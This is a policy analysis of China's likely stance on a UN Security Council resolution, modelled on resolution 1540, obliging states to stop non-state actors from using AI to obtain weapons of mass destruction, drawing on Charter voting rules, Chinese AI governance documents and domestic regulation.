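# China's position on binding international rules against AI misuse and weapons proliferation

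## China's AI proposals and how the Security Council binds states

China is a leading developer of artificial intelligence and one of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. Since 2023 its government has published a series of proposals for governing AI across borders. In them, it favours making rules through the UN, insists on respect for national sovereignty, promises help to developing countries and objects to export controls on technology.

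Governments could make a rule at the UN obliging every state to stop non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, from using AI to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (together, weapons of mass destruction, or WMD). They could model it on resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in 2004 and which obliges all states to keep WMD and related materials from non-state actors. China has a veto in the Council, so it could block an AI version.

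The worry behind such a rule is mostly about know-how. Making one of these weapons takes materials, equipment and expertise, and a small group often lacks the expertise. An AI system could fill part of that gap by explaining technical literature or helping to work out why a procedure failed. Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council's work, warned in *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) that AI applied to biology may help state and non-state actors obtain materials and information relevant to biological weapons. On 24 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Council that AI capabilities now in use on battlefields were within reach of non-state armed groups and could amplify risks in the life sciences, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails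 for AI* (2026). Neither warning came with a measurement of how much AI has helped any real group, and a government that wanted to go slowly could fairly point that out.

### How the Council makes law for everyone

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, the treaty that founded the organisation, all member states give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree to carry out its decisions. According to a UN text quoted in The Global Education Project's *The Middle East*, the Council is the only UN organ that can issue orders to governments, while the others make recommendations.

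The Security Council's strongest orders rest on Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council first determines, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose measures without armed force under Article 41 or with it under Article 42. The Council has wide latitude in making these determinations, which Security Council Report describes as more political than strictly legal, and has used it freely. In 2014, for example, it found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. The Charter's main provisions on peace and security are also technology-neutral.

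How Article 39 applies to AI in general is still unclear. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists this among the Council's practical gaps. The Council affirmed two decades ago, however, that the spread of WMD is itself a threat to peace. An AI resolution could build on that finding without needing a new theory of AI as a threat.

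Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Voting System*, requires nine votes in favour on any non-procedural matter, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any permanent member can therefore veto a draft resolution by voting no.

A permanent member's abstention does not block a Security Council resolution, although "concurring votes", read literally, would require all five permanent members to vote yes. In April 1946 the Soviet Union abstained on a draft about Spain, after its representative explained that a no vote from him would make adoption impossible, and the Council treated the draft as adopted. Dozens of similar cases followed. In a 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice accepted the practice that a permanent member must vote against a resolution to stop it. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian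 access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) traces this history and adds a recent case. In January 2020 the Council renewed the authority for aid deliveries into Syria while China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all abstained. A resolution could pass even if all five permanent members abstained, because yes votes from nine of the ten elected members would be enough.

China can therefore abstain to let a text pass without endorsing it, but the text would still bind China like every other state.

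The other instruments that governments use for AI work quite differently:

| Instrument | Who agrees to it | Whom it binds | Can China alone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council decision under Chapter VII | Nine of 15 members, with no permanent member voting against | Every UN member state | Yes, by voting no |
| Treaty | The states that negotiate and join it | Only the states that join | Usually not, but it can stay out |
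| General Assembly resolution | A majority of the states voting | No state; it is a recommendation | No |
| Declaration | The governments that sign | No state in law | No, but it can decline to sign |

Most of what governments have agreed on AI and security falls in the bottom two rows of the table. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain. On 31 December 2025, four Council members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and international security. The statement avoided the question of who should govern AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes this to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

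A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, so a group looking for a permissive place to work would look for a state that had not. A Council decision would bind every UN member, but it would also let 15 governments make rules for all the others. Pakistan disputed that power in 2004, even as it voted for resolution 1540.

### What resolution 1540 requires

The Council adopted the resolution on 28 April 2004 by 15 votes to none. The voting record, the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004), lists China among the 15. The text invokes Chapter VII, and each of its first three operative paragraphs (the numbered ones that contain the instructions) opens with a form of "Decides", the verb that signals an obligation. The full wording is in the United Nations' *Security Council decides all states shall act to prevent proliferation* (2004). In substance:

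- Paragraph 1 forbids states to help, in any way, non-state actors that try to develop or make WMD or the means of delivering them, or to obtain, hold, move, pass on or use them.
- Paragraph 2 obliges states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing these things, in particular for terrorist purposes. The laws must also reach attempts, accomplices, and people who assist or finance the activity.
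- Paragraph 3 obliges states to set up domestic controls. They must account for and secure sensitive items, protect them physically, police their borders against trafficking and brokering, and control exports and trans-shipment, with penalties for violations.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities within its scope. This definition is broader than "terrorist" and covers a lone chemist, a smuggling network or a private company, whatever their motives. It excludes a scientist who works lawfully in a government's own weapons programme. It could also cover an AI developer that did something within the resolution's scope.

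The Council left much to national governments. States must pass "appropriate effective" laws "in accordance with their national procedures", and Gunter Pleuger, the German ambassador who presided over the meeting, said the Council set the goals and states wrote the concrete rules. The later paragraphs use even weaker language. In paragraph 4 the Council calls on states to develop national control lists when necessary, in paragraph 5 it invites capable states to help those that lack the laws or resources, and in paragraph 8 it calls for cooperation against trafficking.

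The 1540 Committee, made up of all Council members, monitors how states carry out the resolution, and the Council asked for first reports within six months. The resolution does not authorise anyone to punish a state that falls short; that would require a further Council decision. It also protects states' rights and obligations under the three main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

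### What an AI counterpart would add

Resolution 1540 already covers part of the problem. Paragraph 2 obliges every state to outlaw attempts to make chemical weapons, and knowingly assisting such attempts, whatever tools are used. That includes using a chatbot while trying to make a nerve agent.

The gap is in paragraph 3. Its controls apply to the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials". By these the Council meant goods and technology with a use in such weapons that either fall under an international treaty or arrangement on the subject or appear on a state's own control list. An AI model could count as technology, but if no treaty or arrangement covers it and a state has not listed it, paragraph 3 does not clearly require that state to do anything about it. The specific duties also suit physical goods that have to be stored, guarded and carried across borders. An AI model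 is a set of computer files, so once its developer has published them for download, there is no physical stock or shipment to control.

An AI counterpart to resolution 1540 would therefore have to cover AI systems and the companies behind them. It might follow that resolution's order, first barring states from giving AI assistance to non-state actors that seek WMD and requiring states to criminalise the use of AI for that purpose. It might then require domestic controls over the most capable models, such as tests of whether a model gives meaningful help with a weapon, safeguards against such help, and protection of the model's files against theft. It would probably also provide for reports to a committee and aid for poorer states, as resolution 1540 does. A further clause might control the export of AI models or chips, which would be an obvious source of friction with China.

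The Council has adopted nothing of this kind. It held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and has returned to the subject several times, but those and related meetings have mainly produced statements. On 11 September 2026 it expressed deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, particularly the internet and drones. It did so in a presidential statement, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026), and such statements create no legal duties for states. The Council did pass a technology-related resolution on 19 October 2026, but it was about protecting children in armed conflict from digital risks, as Abdulhameed reported in *UN Security Council adopts resolution to protect children from digital risks* (2026). In the debate of 24 November, Guterres was still asking governments to work toward a multilateral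 framework for managing AI risks. He did want a legally binding instrument negotiated urgently, but on lethal autonomous weapons.

Russia's vote is in doubt as well as China's. Russia has questioned how AI as a general theme relates to the Council's mandate, and the Center on International Cooperation judges that the permanent members lack the consensus to create even a dedicated AI committee or agenda item. A resolution limited to WMD and non-state actors would be narrower, and all five permanent members have voted for such a resolution before.

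### China's four documents

China's position on AI and on arms control is spread over four main documents, which differ a good deal in legal weight.

The earliest of these proposals is the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative), which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. The text (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023) is a non-binding statement of principles addressed to all countries. One of the principles calls on them to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists.

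The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (the 2025 Action Plan) followed on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points range from digital infrastructure and data to safety testing and aid for developing countries, with the UN as the "main channel" for the work. The 2025 Action Plan is more practical in tone than the Initiative, but it is also a set of proposals without legal force (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

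On 27 November 2025, China's State Council Information Office released *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper setting out the government's official policy. The 2025 white paper covers nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons, and treats AI, along with outer space and cyberspace, as an emerging field that lacks international rules.

The fourth is a treaty to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its governance. WAICO is therefore separate from the UN, although Guterres attended the ceremony.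 More states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by then, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

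### Back, shape or block

If a government brought an AI counterpart to resolution 1540 before the Council, China could respond in three ways:

- Back: China votes yes on the text largely as its sponsors drafted it.
- Shape: China votes yes or abstains after changes to the text.
- Block: China vetoes the text, or prevents a vote on it.

The word "largely" separates backing from shaping. Some redrafting is normal; the sponsors of resolution 1540 spent six months on their first version, and it still changed in the following weeks. A change of substance, such as the loss of a duty or a new exemption, would count as shaping. An abstention on an unchanged text fits none of the three categories exactly, but the resolution would pass, so the effect would be very different from blocking.

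To veto a draft resolution, China would have to vote against it in public, and since 2022 any veto has automatically led to a General Assembly meeting on the disputed issue (UN Geneva, 2024). Drafts can also be blocked less visibly, before they reach a vote. Negotiations can stall over a single term, as on Gaza, where some governments wanted the text to say "ceasefire" and others "cessation of hostilities". A sponsor who expects a veto may also never put the draft forward, which leaves no vote on record to show who stopped it.

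## What China counts as misuse of AI

When Chinese officials talk about the misuse of AI, they may mean a terrorist getting help with a weapon, a foreign government spreading disinformation, or an army using AI recklessly. They also warn, often in the same speech, of AI systems escaping human control, which could happen without anyone misusing them. A text modelled on resolution 1540 would deal almost entirely with terrorists. A Chinese promise to fight misuse is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how China would vote on such a text.

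The Chinese wording is just as loose, and neither the 2023 Initiative nor the 2025 Action Plan defines its terms for misuse. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by non-state actors from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, quotes the Initiative as pairing 恶用 (malicious use) with 滥用 (abuse, or indiscriminate use). The official English version of the Initiative has "misuse and malicious use", while the Action Plan has "misuse and abuse". At the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, warned against both intentional and unintentional misuse of AI weapon systems (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*).

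### What a text against proliferation would cover

Misuse by terrorists and criminals comes closest to the subject of resolution 1540. In the 2023 Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for joint work against the malicious use of AI by terrorists, "extreme forces" and transnational organised crime. Three months earlier, Zhang had gone further, telling the Council that abuse by terrorist or extremist forces would pose a significant threat to international peace and security. Chapter VII duties depend on a finding of that kind, so someone drafting a resolution could cite his statement. But he drew no legal conclusion from it, and diplomats use such phrases freely.

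Even here the overlap is partial. A resolution against proliferation would apply to a group that wanted AI for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, but not to a gang that used it for fraud or a terrorist cell that used it for recruitment videos. Chinese writers often treat all of these together. Li Qiang, a military-law scholar who contributed to the collection by 鲁 and colleagues, lists dangers from non-state actors that include terrorist attacks, separatism, influence on elections, hate speech and breaches of privacy. A draft that obliged states to suppress "misuse of AI by non-state actors" without specifying the acts could cover the whole list, and many governments would not want the Security Council telling them to police separatism. Resolution 1540 avoids this problem by naming each forbidden act.

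In its 2023 Initiative, China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. The offender is usually another state or someone working for one. Such interference need not involve a weapon, so a text against proliferation would not cover it. Chinese negotiators could still ask for a line on non-interference in the preamble, and the sponsors would give up little by accepting it as long as it created no duty.

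A 1540-style text would generally not cover military misuse by states, because resolution 1540 excludes people who act under a state's lawful authority. China directs its demands on military AI at governments. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) asked for prudence, a people-centred approach and multilateral rules, to build trust between states and prevent an arms race. In June 2026 Shen, China's disarmament ambassador, described military AI as an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). So China is asking armies to use AI responsibly rather than give it up. Autonomous weapons have their own negotiations. A 1540-style text would, however, cover a state that gave a militia an AI tool for designing chemical weapons, because paragraph 1 of resolution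 1540 already forbids such help to non-state actors.

Humans may lose control of an AI system without anyone misusing it. Zhang compared this danger to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people always to be able to press a stop button. The governments that adopted resolution 1540 presumably had people and organisations in mind, and its central duty, to prohibit and punish, makes little sense when applied to software. Still, a developer that tests a model before release, monitors its behaviour and can switch it off has some protection against both a runaway system and a terrorist customer.

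### The 2023 and 2025 documents side by side

The 2023 Initiative touches on all four subjects. The 2025 Action Plan, also from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, drops most of them and keeps the management tools:

| Subject | 2023 Initiative | 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists and organised crime | Countries should fight their misuse of AI together | No mention |
| Interference in other states | China opposes it | No mention, beyond general respect for sovereignty |
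| Military AI | Countries, especially major ones, should be prudent | No mention |
| Human control | AI should always remain under human control | "Controllability" as a general aim |
| Risk testing | A testing system based on risk levels | A system for risk testing and evaluation |
| Tiered management | Yes | Yes, as something to "explore" |
| Traceability | Developers should build AI that people can trace | Traceability systems for AI services, to prevent misuse |
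| Nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | No mention | No mention |

The Initiative already included the risk testing, tiered management and traceability found in the Action Plan, so these measures did not replace the fight against terrorists. Risk testing means trying out a system to find what harm it could do. Tiered management puts heavier duties on riskier systems. Traceability means keeping records that let an investigator follow an AI request or output back to the people responsible.

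The 2023 Initiative treats traceability as a quality that developers should build into AI, while the 2025 Action Plan treats it as a management system for AI services, with the stated purpose of preventing misuse. Such a system could work well for a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers, but it would do much less for a model that anyone can download, because the company no longer sees what users ask. The Initiative also favours releasing AI as open source, so China was encouraging the kind of release that makes tracing hardest. The Action Plan qualifies this support a little by calling for safety guidelines for open-source communities and for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, which leaves room to withhold sensitive technology.

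The Action Plan dropped the mention of terrorists, but probably not because Beijing had lost interest in them. Within eight months of the plan, Chinese bodies had issued technical guidance on keeping weapons knowledge from terrorists, published a white paper that mentions non-state actors acquiring WMD, and named AI in a statement to the Security Council.

Li Qiang, in the collection by 鲁 and colleagues, treats the Initiative and the Action Plan as a single policy and says it guards against misuse by non-state actors. The wording allows this reading because it covers misuse by anyone, including terrorists. But a government could carry out everything in the Action Plan's safety section without considering weapons.

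The omission of terrorism seems to have more to do with the kind of document this is. It also dropped interference, military AI, and the Initiative's criticism of "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures". It kept mostly a programme of infrastructure, data, standards and training, for companies and researchers as well as governments. China was also looking for partners, and by October 2025 Shen was inviting states to help prepare WAICO. The drafters seem to have removed anything contentious. This is an inference, but it accounts for all the omissions, whereas a loss of interest in terrorism would account for only one.

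A split between government offices is a less likely cause, if the arrangements of 2026 are a guide. The list of speeches on the *Statements and Documents* page of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs identifies Sun Xiaobo as the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs in August 2026 and as head of its Arms Control Department in October. A draft resolution on AI and WMD would probably go to him in both roles.

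### Where China connects AI with proliferation

The 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office does not explicitly link AI to the risk of non-state actors acquiring WMD. The chapter on nonproliferation attributes a "more multifaceted" risk of such acquisition to scientific and technological progress, without naming AI. The chapter on emerging fields has a section on AI, but that section is about military uses, and its promise to reduce proliferation risks is made in that context. Readers can infer the link from the two chapters, and the government probably expected them to.

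Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, did so on 16 March 2026. The Council was discussing the work of the 1540 Committee, which is due to carry out a comprehensive review of the resolution in 2027. UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2026) has the whole speech, in an automatic transcript that twice turns 1540 into 1514. Fu praised the resolution's "irreplaceable role" and then made four points:

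1. Countries should deal with the root causes of proliferation through genuine multilateralism. The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons form the legal framework together with resolution 1540, and all parties should comply with them.
2. Member states have the main responsibility for carrying out the resolution. They should fill gaps in their laws, institutions and expertise, and the Committee should help in ways that respect their wishes and circumstances.
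3. AI, 3D printing, gene editing and synthetic biology bring great opportunities and serious security risks. All countries should strengthen their oversight of these technologies to prevent non-state actors from abusing them for proliferation. The UN should be the main channel for developing global rules and standards that have broad consensus.
4. Nonproliferation should not come at the expense of scientific progress. China opposes the abuse of export controls and sanctions in its name.

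The third point is the closest these Chinese texts come to an AI counterpart of resolution 1540. Like the resolution, it addresses proliferation by non-state actors and makes every government responsible for preventing it. But the resolution compels governments to act, whereas Fu said only that they "should" and did not ask the Council to require it. His call for rules with broad consensus could even become an argument against a Council resolution, which can pass with nine votes.

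Xinhua's English and Chinese reports differ on what he asked for. The English report, *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026), mentions the need for global governance frameworks but omits the call for every country to strengthen its own oversight. The Chinese report, *中国代表:解决防扩散问题需要坚持真正的多边主义* (2026), includes that call and uses the word 监管 (regulation or supervision). The Chinese report agrees with the UN transcript, so it is more reliable. The difference matters because paragraph 3 of resolution 1540 requires domestic regulation of sensitive materials.

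Ambassador Fu gave the speech to the Security Council and addressed the resolution directly, so it is good evidence that China accepts the resolution's aim. It is much weaker evidence of the means China would accept, because AI was one of four technologies Fu listed and he proposed no new instrument. In the English transcript, he also used "abuse" for both what non-state actors do with technology and what some governments do with export controls. A Chinese negotiator would probably want both complaints in any text.

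Some Chinese scholars would go further. In the collection by 鲁 and colleagues, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University proposes a binding global mechanism that borrows from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The mechanism would set minimum standards for safety reviews of open-source models, with regular assessments and a fund to help countries comply. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at the Tsinghua centre, wants UN discussions to spell out each state's core responsibility for preventing the misuse and spread of AI, as a step towards a nonproliferation framework for AI. This work is not government policy, but officials may well read it because the centre takes research commissions from the foreign ministry, among others.

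### What Chinese rules require at home

If the UN Security Council adopted an AI counterpart to resolution 1540, China would have to apply it to its own companies. Voting for it would be easier for China if Chinese law already imposed many of the same requirements.

China's most specific rules on AI and weapons knowledge are voluntary and appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. A standards committee called TC260 and the national computer emergency centre released the framework in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet and AI regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes the framework's warning of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". "Loss of control" here refers to ordinary proliferation, in which dangerous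 knowledge reaches people who should not have it, rather than to AI systems escaping human control. The reasoning, according to China Daily (2025), is that developers train models on very broad collections of data, which may include basic knowledge about such weapons.

The Framework's remedy is to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training. The first version, from 2024, already included this rule, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). The rule is sensible but does little. The Framework itself warns about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up outside documents while it answers a question. A model can look up a document this way even if its developer left it out of training. Someone who downloads an open model can also train it further on any data they like.

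In the collection by 鲁 and colleagues, Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre argues that the danger comes less from secret data than from a model's ability to gather scattered public information and explain it to a beginner. She cites a December 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation, in which three American models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. A developer can't filter out that ability without also weakening the model for legitimate science. Xiao therefore wants developers to test models for misuse before publishing them, and to restrict the release of any that have shown dangerous capabilities with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

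Framework 2.0 warns that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but it proposes only a stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer call this remedy unsatisfying, though they regard the document as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open-weight models, which the government has generally supported. The Framework also grades AI risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on a system's capability, where it is used and on what scale (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). Regulators could one day use a system of this kind to decide which models need weapons-related tests.

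China's binding rules are broader and vaguer. China has no single AI law like the European Union's. Li Qiang, in the collection by 鲁 and colleagues, describes a patchwork of laws, State Council regulations and ministry rules, all of them legally binding:

- The Cybersecurity Law, which China amended in 2025 to bring in AI, calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and assessment, and stronger safety regulation.
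- The Biosecurity Law, the Cybersecurity Law and several regulations require systems for reporting incidents.
- Rules from 2025 require visible or hidden labels on AI-generated content, which can help investigators trace it.
- Interim measures govern generative AI services, and other laws protect personal information and data.

China also has export control legislation for dual-use goods, and the white paper from China's State Council Information Office lists the Criminal Law among the country's nonproliferation laws. Someone in China who tried to make a nerve agent with a chatbot's help would presumably face prosecution for the attempt. But Li describes no rule requiring developers to find out whether their models would give that help. According to Sheehan and Singer, the aim of controlling politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination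 and jobs as secondary concerns.

Developers' actual practices are harder to establish. In July 2025, 18 companies responded to AI safety commitments from a Chinese industry alliance and disclosed 43 practices. These included risk baselines, emergency plans and methods of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But Li's examples from individual companies have little to do with weapons. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, simulates attacks and uses the results to fix weaknesses and get better at recognising false information. Alibaba and Kuaishou add hidden labels to AI content. Xiaohongshu, a social media platform, trains its model to better handle questions about medicine, finance and children.

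For comparison, the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes filters specifically for biological and chemical weapons in the American model Grok-4. Chinese companies may run similar filters and tests that Li does not mention, so the omission is weak evidence that they lack them. But other accounts also suggest that testing is immature. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating the most serious AI risks lagged behind that of the United States. Three months later, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety in industry by the Chinese state research institute CAICT, described AI safety defences as still exploratory and said that testing was getting harder.

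Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. TC260 published a draft plan of technical standards four months after the first Framework, and some of those standards, on labelling AI content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after the release of Framework 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. If a later standard or law made weapons-related testing compulsory, China could accept the same duty in a Council resolution with little extra burden. Until then, a binding duty to test would probably require more of Chinese developers than their own government does, and the makers of open models would be most affected.

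Framework 2.0 also covers loss of control in the other sense, that of AI systems escaping human control. An appendix lists human control as its first principle, and the Framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that AI development must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival, according to China Daily. In a commentary quoted by Sheehan and Singer, he said the Framework had brought two existential risks into policy: the use of AI to develop WMD, and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

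Hong was giving a scholar's reading of voluntary guidance. Worry about runaway systems does not amount to support for an AI version of resolution 1540. A government that mainly feared such systems would want limits on what the most powerful developers and states build, which a rule about terrorists and weapons would not provide. Sponsors of such a rule could still cite that fear when arguing for compulsory testing, because the same laboratories could check a model for both dangers before its release.

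## UN-centred governance and capacity-building

Chinese officials want states to make AI rules through the UN, but the UN makes rules in several ways, and some of them give small states much more say than others. "UN-centred" governance, a common shorthand for China's position, can mean at least three things:

- Universal membership: every state can take part.
- Consensus: a rule passes only if no participating state formally objects.
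- Security Council authority: the Council decides, and every UN member must comply.

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, but a majority there can outvote the rest. The Security Council can bind all 193 with nine votes. A government could therefore sincerely ask the UN to lead on AI and still oppose an AI counterpart to Security Council resolution 1540.

### What Chinese officials ask of the UN

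When Chinese officials call for UN-centred governance, they mostly mean universal membership and consensus. In the 2025 Action Plan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for an inclusive system that uses the UN as its main channel and respects national sovereignty and differences in development. It also backed two new bodies that the General Assembly was setting up. The plan does not mention the Security Council.

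In October 2025, Sun told the General Assembly's disarmament committee on China's behalf that the UN should be the main platform for preventing the misuse of emerging technologies (*Statement at the General Debate*). He called for universality and inclusiveness and opposed "discriminatory and exclusive standards". He also wanted governments to strengthen the committee, the Disarmament Commission and the Conference on Disarmament. The Conference is far from universal, with only 65 members, and any one of them can block a decision.

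Sun had reason to praise the committee he was addressing, so his failure to mention the Security Council proves little by itself. Fu Cong's March 2026 speech is better evidence because he was speaking to the Council when he called for AI rules with broad consensus, and he did not ask it to write them.

China accepts the UN Security Council's authority and has good reasons to value it. It has a veto there, and it regularly objects when other governments impose sanctions that the Council has not authorised. In those disputes, the Council's authority limits what the United States and its allies can do on their own. Valuing that authority does not necessarily mean supporting its use to create new duties for everyone, including Chinese companies.

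A Council resolution would therefore only partly fit China's idea of the UN. It would come from a UN organ using powers that every member accepted in the Charter, but 178 member states would have no vote, and most would have no seat in the negotiations. Pakistan raised a similar complaint about resolution 1540. The complaint may carry more weight for AI, because almost every government hopes to use the technology in its civilian economy.

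At the launch of WAICO in July 2026, Guterres said that a handful of countries could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A diplomat who opposed an AI resolution in the Security Council could quote him, although he was not talking about the Council.

Sponsors could narrow the gap by sharing the draft with all UN members early, holding an open meeting before the vote and asking the General Assembly to welcome the result. China could then present the text as the product of wide consultation, though 15 governments would still have made the decision.

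### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Action Plan, China backed two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly decided in September 2024 to create them and set out how they would work in resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025.

The Panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise what research has found about AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Their reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, much like those of the UN's climate panel. The Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments, companies, researchers and others discuss AI policy. It first met in Geneva in July 2026.

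Neither body can make binding rules. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that the UN's civilian AI initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that no treaty is being discussed. He is scathing about the UN's record and thinks its failure to regulate AI has left room for newcomers such as WAICO.

The draft terms that the UN (2025) circulated in July 2025 also limited both bodies to the non-military domain. This would exclude autonomous weapons and battlefield AI, but not necessarily a terrorist's use of a commercial chatbot, since the chatbot and the company behind it are both civilian. The Panel could, for example, review the evidence on how much current models help an untrained person make a chemical weapon. Governments have little agreed evidence on this, and China would find it harder to dismiss a review from a body it supports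 than one from an American laboratory.

The General Assembly includes every UN member state, but it did not approve the Panel's members by consensus. The vote in February 2026 was 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. In September 2025, an American official had told the Security Council that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Either the United States or China could veto an AI counterpart to resolution 1540.

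### Capacity-building as a demand and an offer

Capacity-building means training, infrastructure and technical help that let poorer states develop and govern a technology. In Chinese diplomacy it is partly a demand. The Action Plan encourages leading AI countries to work with developing countries on infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and datasets. Sun's 2025 statement put capacity-building next to the removal of "man-made barriers to science and technology", linking help for poorer states to China's own complaint about export controls.

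China's call for capacity-building is also an offer of help, because China is one of the leading countries in AI and has training, computing power and open models to share. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese draft on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, as resolution 78/311. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, including the United States. China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March. Both resolutions are recommendations about civilian AI, so in 2024, at least, the two governments could support each other's texts when these imposed no duties.

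That September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented an AI capacity-building plan in New York. China promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025 and proposed cooperation on infrastructure, industrial uses, data and safety. On 17 July 2026, China's economic planning agency and other departments issued a newer plan for international cooperation. It covers eight areas, including data, computing power, open-source development and digital skills, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Almost all the measures China Daily lists are ways of supplying AI, and none deals with weapons.

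Help of this kind would matter to an AI counterpart to resolution 1540. Almost any state can outlaw using AI to make a nerve agent, but far fewer have the people and computers to test whether a model would help someone do it. The Action Plan proposes platforms through which countries recognise each other's safety assessments. This could help a country without a laboratory, which could then rely on another country's tests. If China ran those tests, Chinese testers would also gain some influence over which models its partners accept.

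The computing power and open models that China offers can help a criminal as well as a health ministry in the same country. China's July 2026 plan asks for open-source communities that are secure and well governed as well as open, but a sponsor would want to know what "well governed" requires before a model is released. China's partners are attracted by access to the technology, and they might resent a resolution that imposed testing duties without providing the training and equipment to carry them out. That would give China a popular reason to ask for changes.

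### What WAICO can do

WAICO is the largest of China's capacity-building projects and the only one based on a treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country had formally announced it would join before the signing a year later, but membership then grew quickly.

WAICO had 37 members in August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Sixteen were in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). No EU country had joined, and neither had the United States, India or Japan. SESEC adds that most members have limited technological capabilities of their own.

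Magliveras goes through the founding agreement article by article. It gives WAICO these functions:

- matching members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them
- building capacity
- coordinating members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- encouraging joint research and open-source development
- promoting global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work
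- cooperating with other international organisations.

A Council of all the member states makes the decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to meet. If it can't reach consensus, it can decide by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26 of them, and 18 votes would be enough even if all 26 voted. As Magliveras describes the rules, China has one vote and no veto, so it accepted that it could be outvoted in its own organisation.

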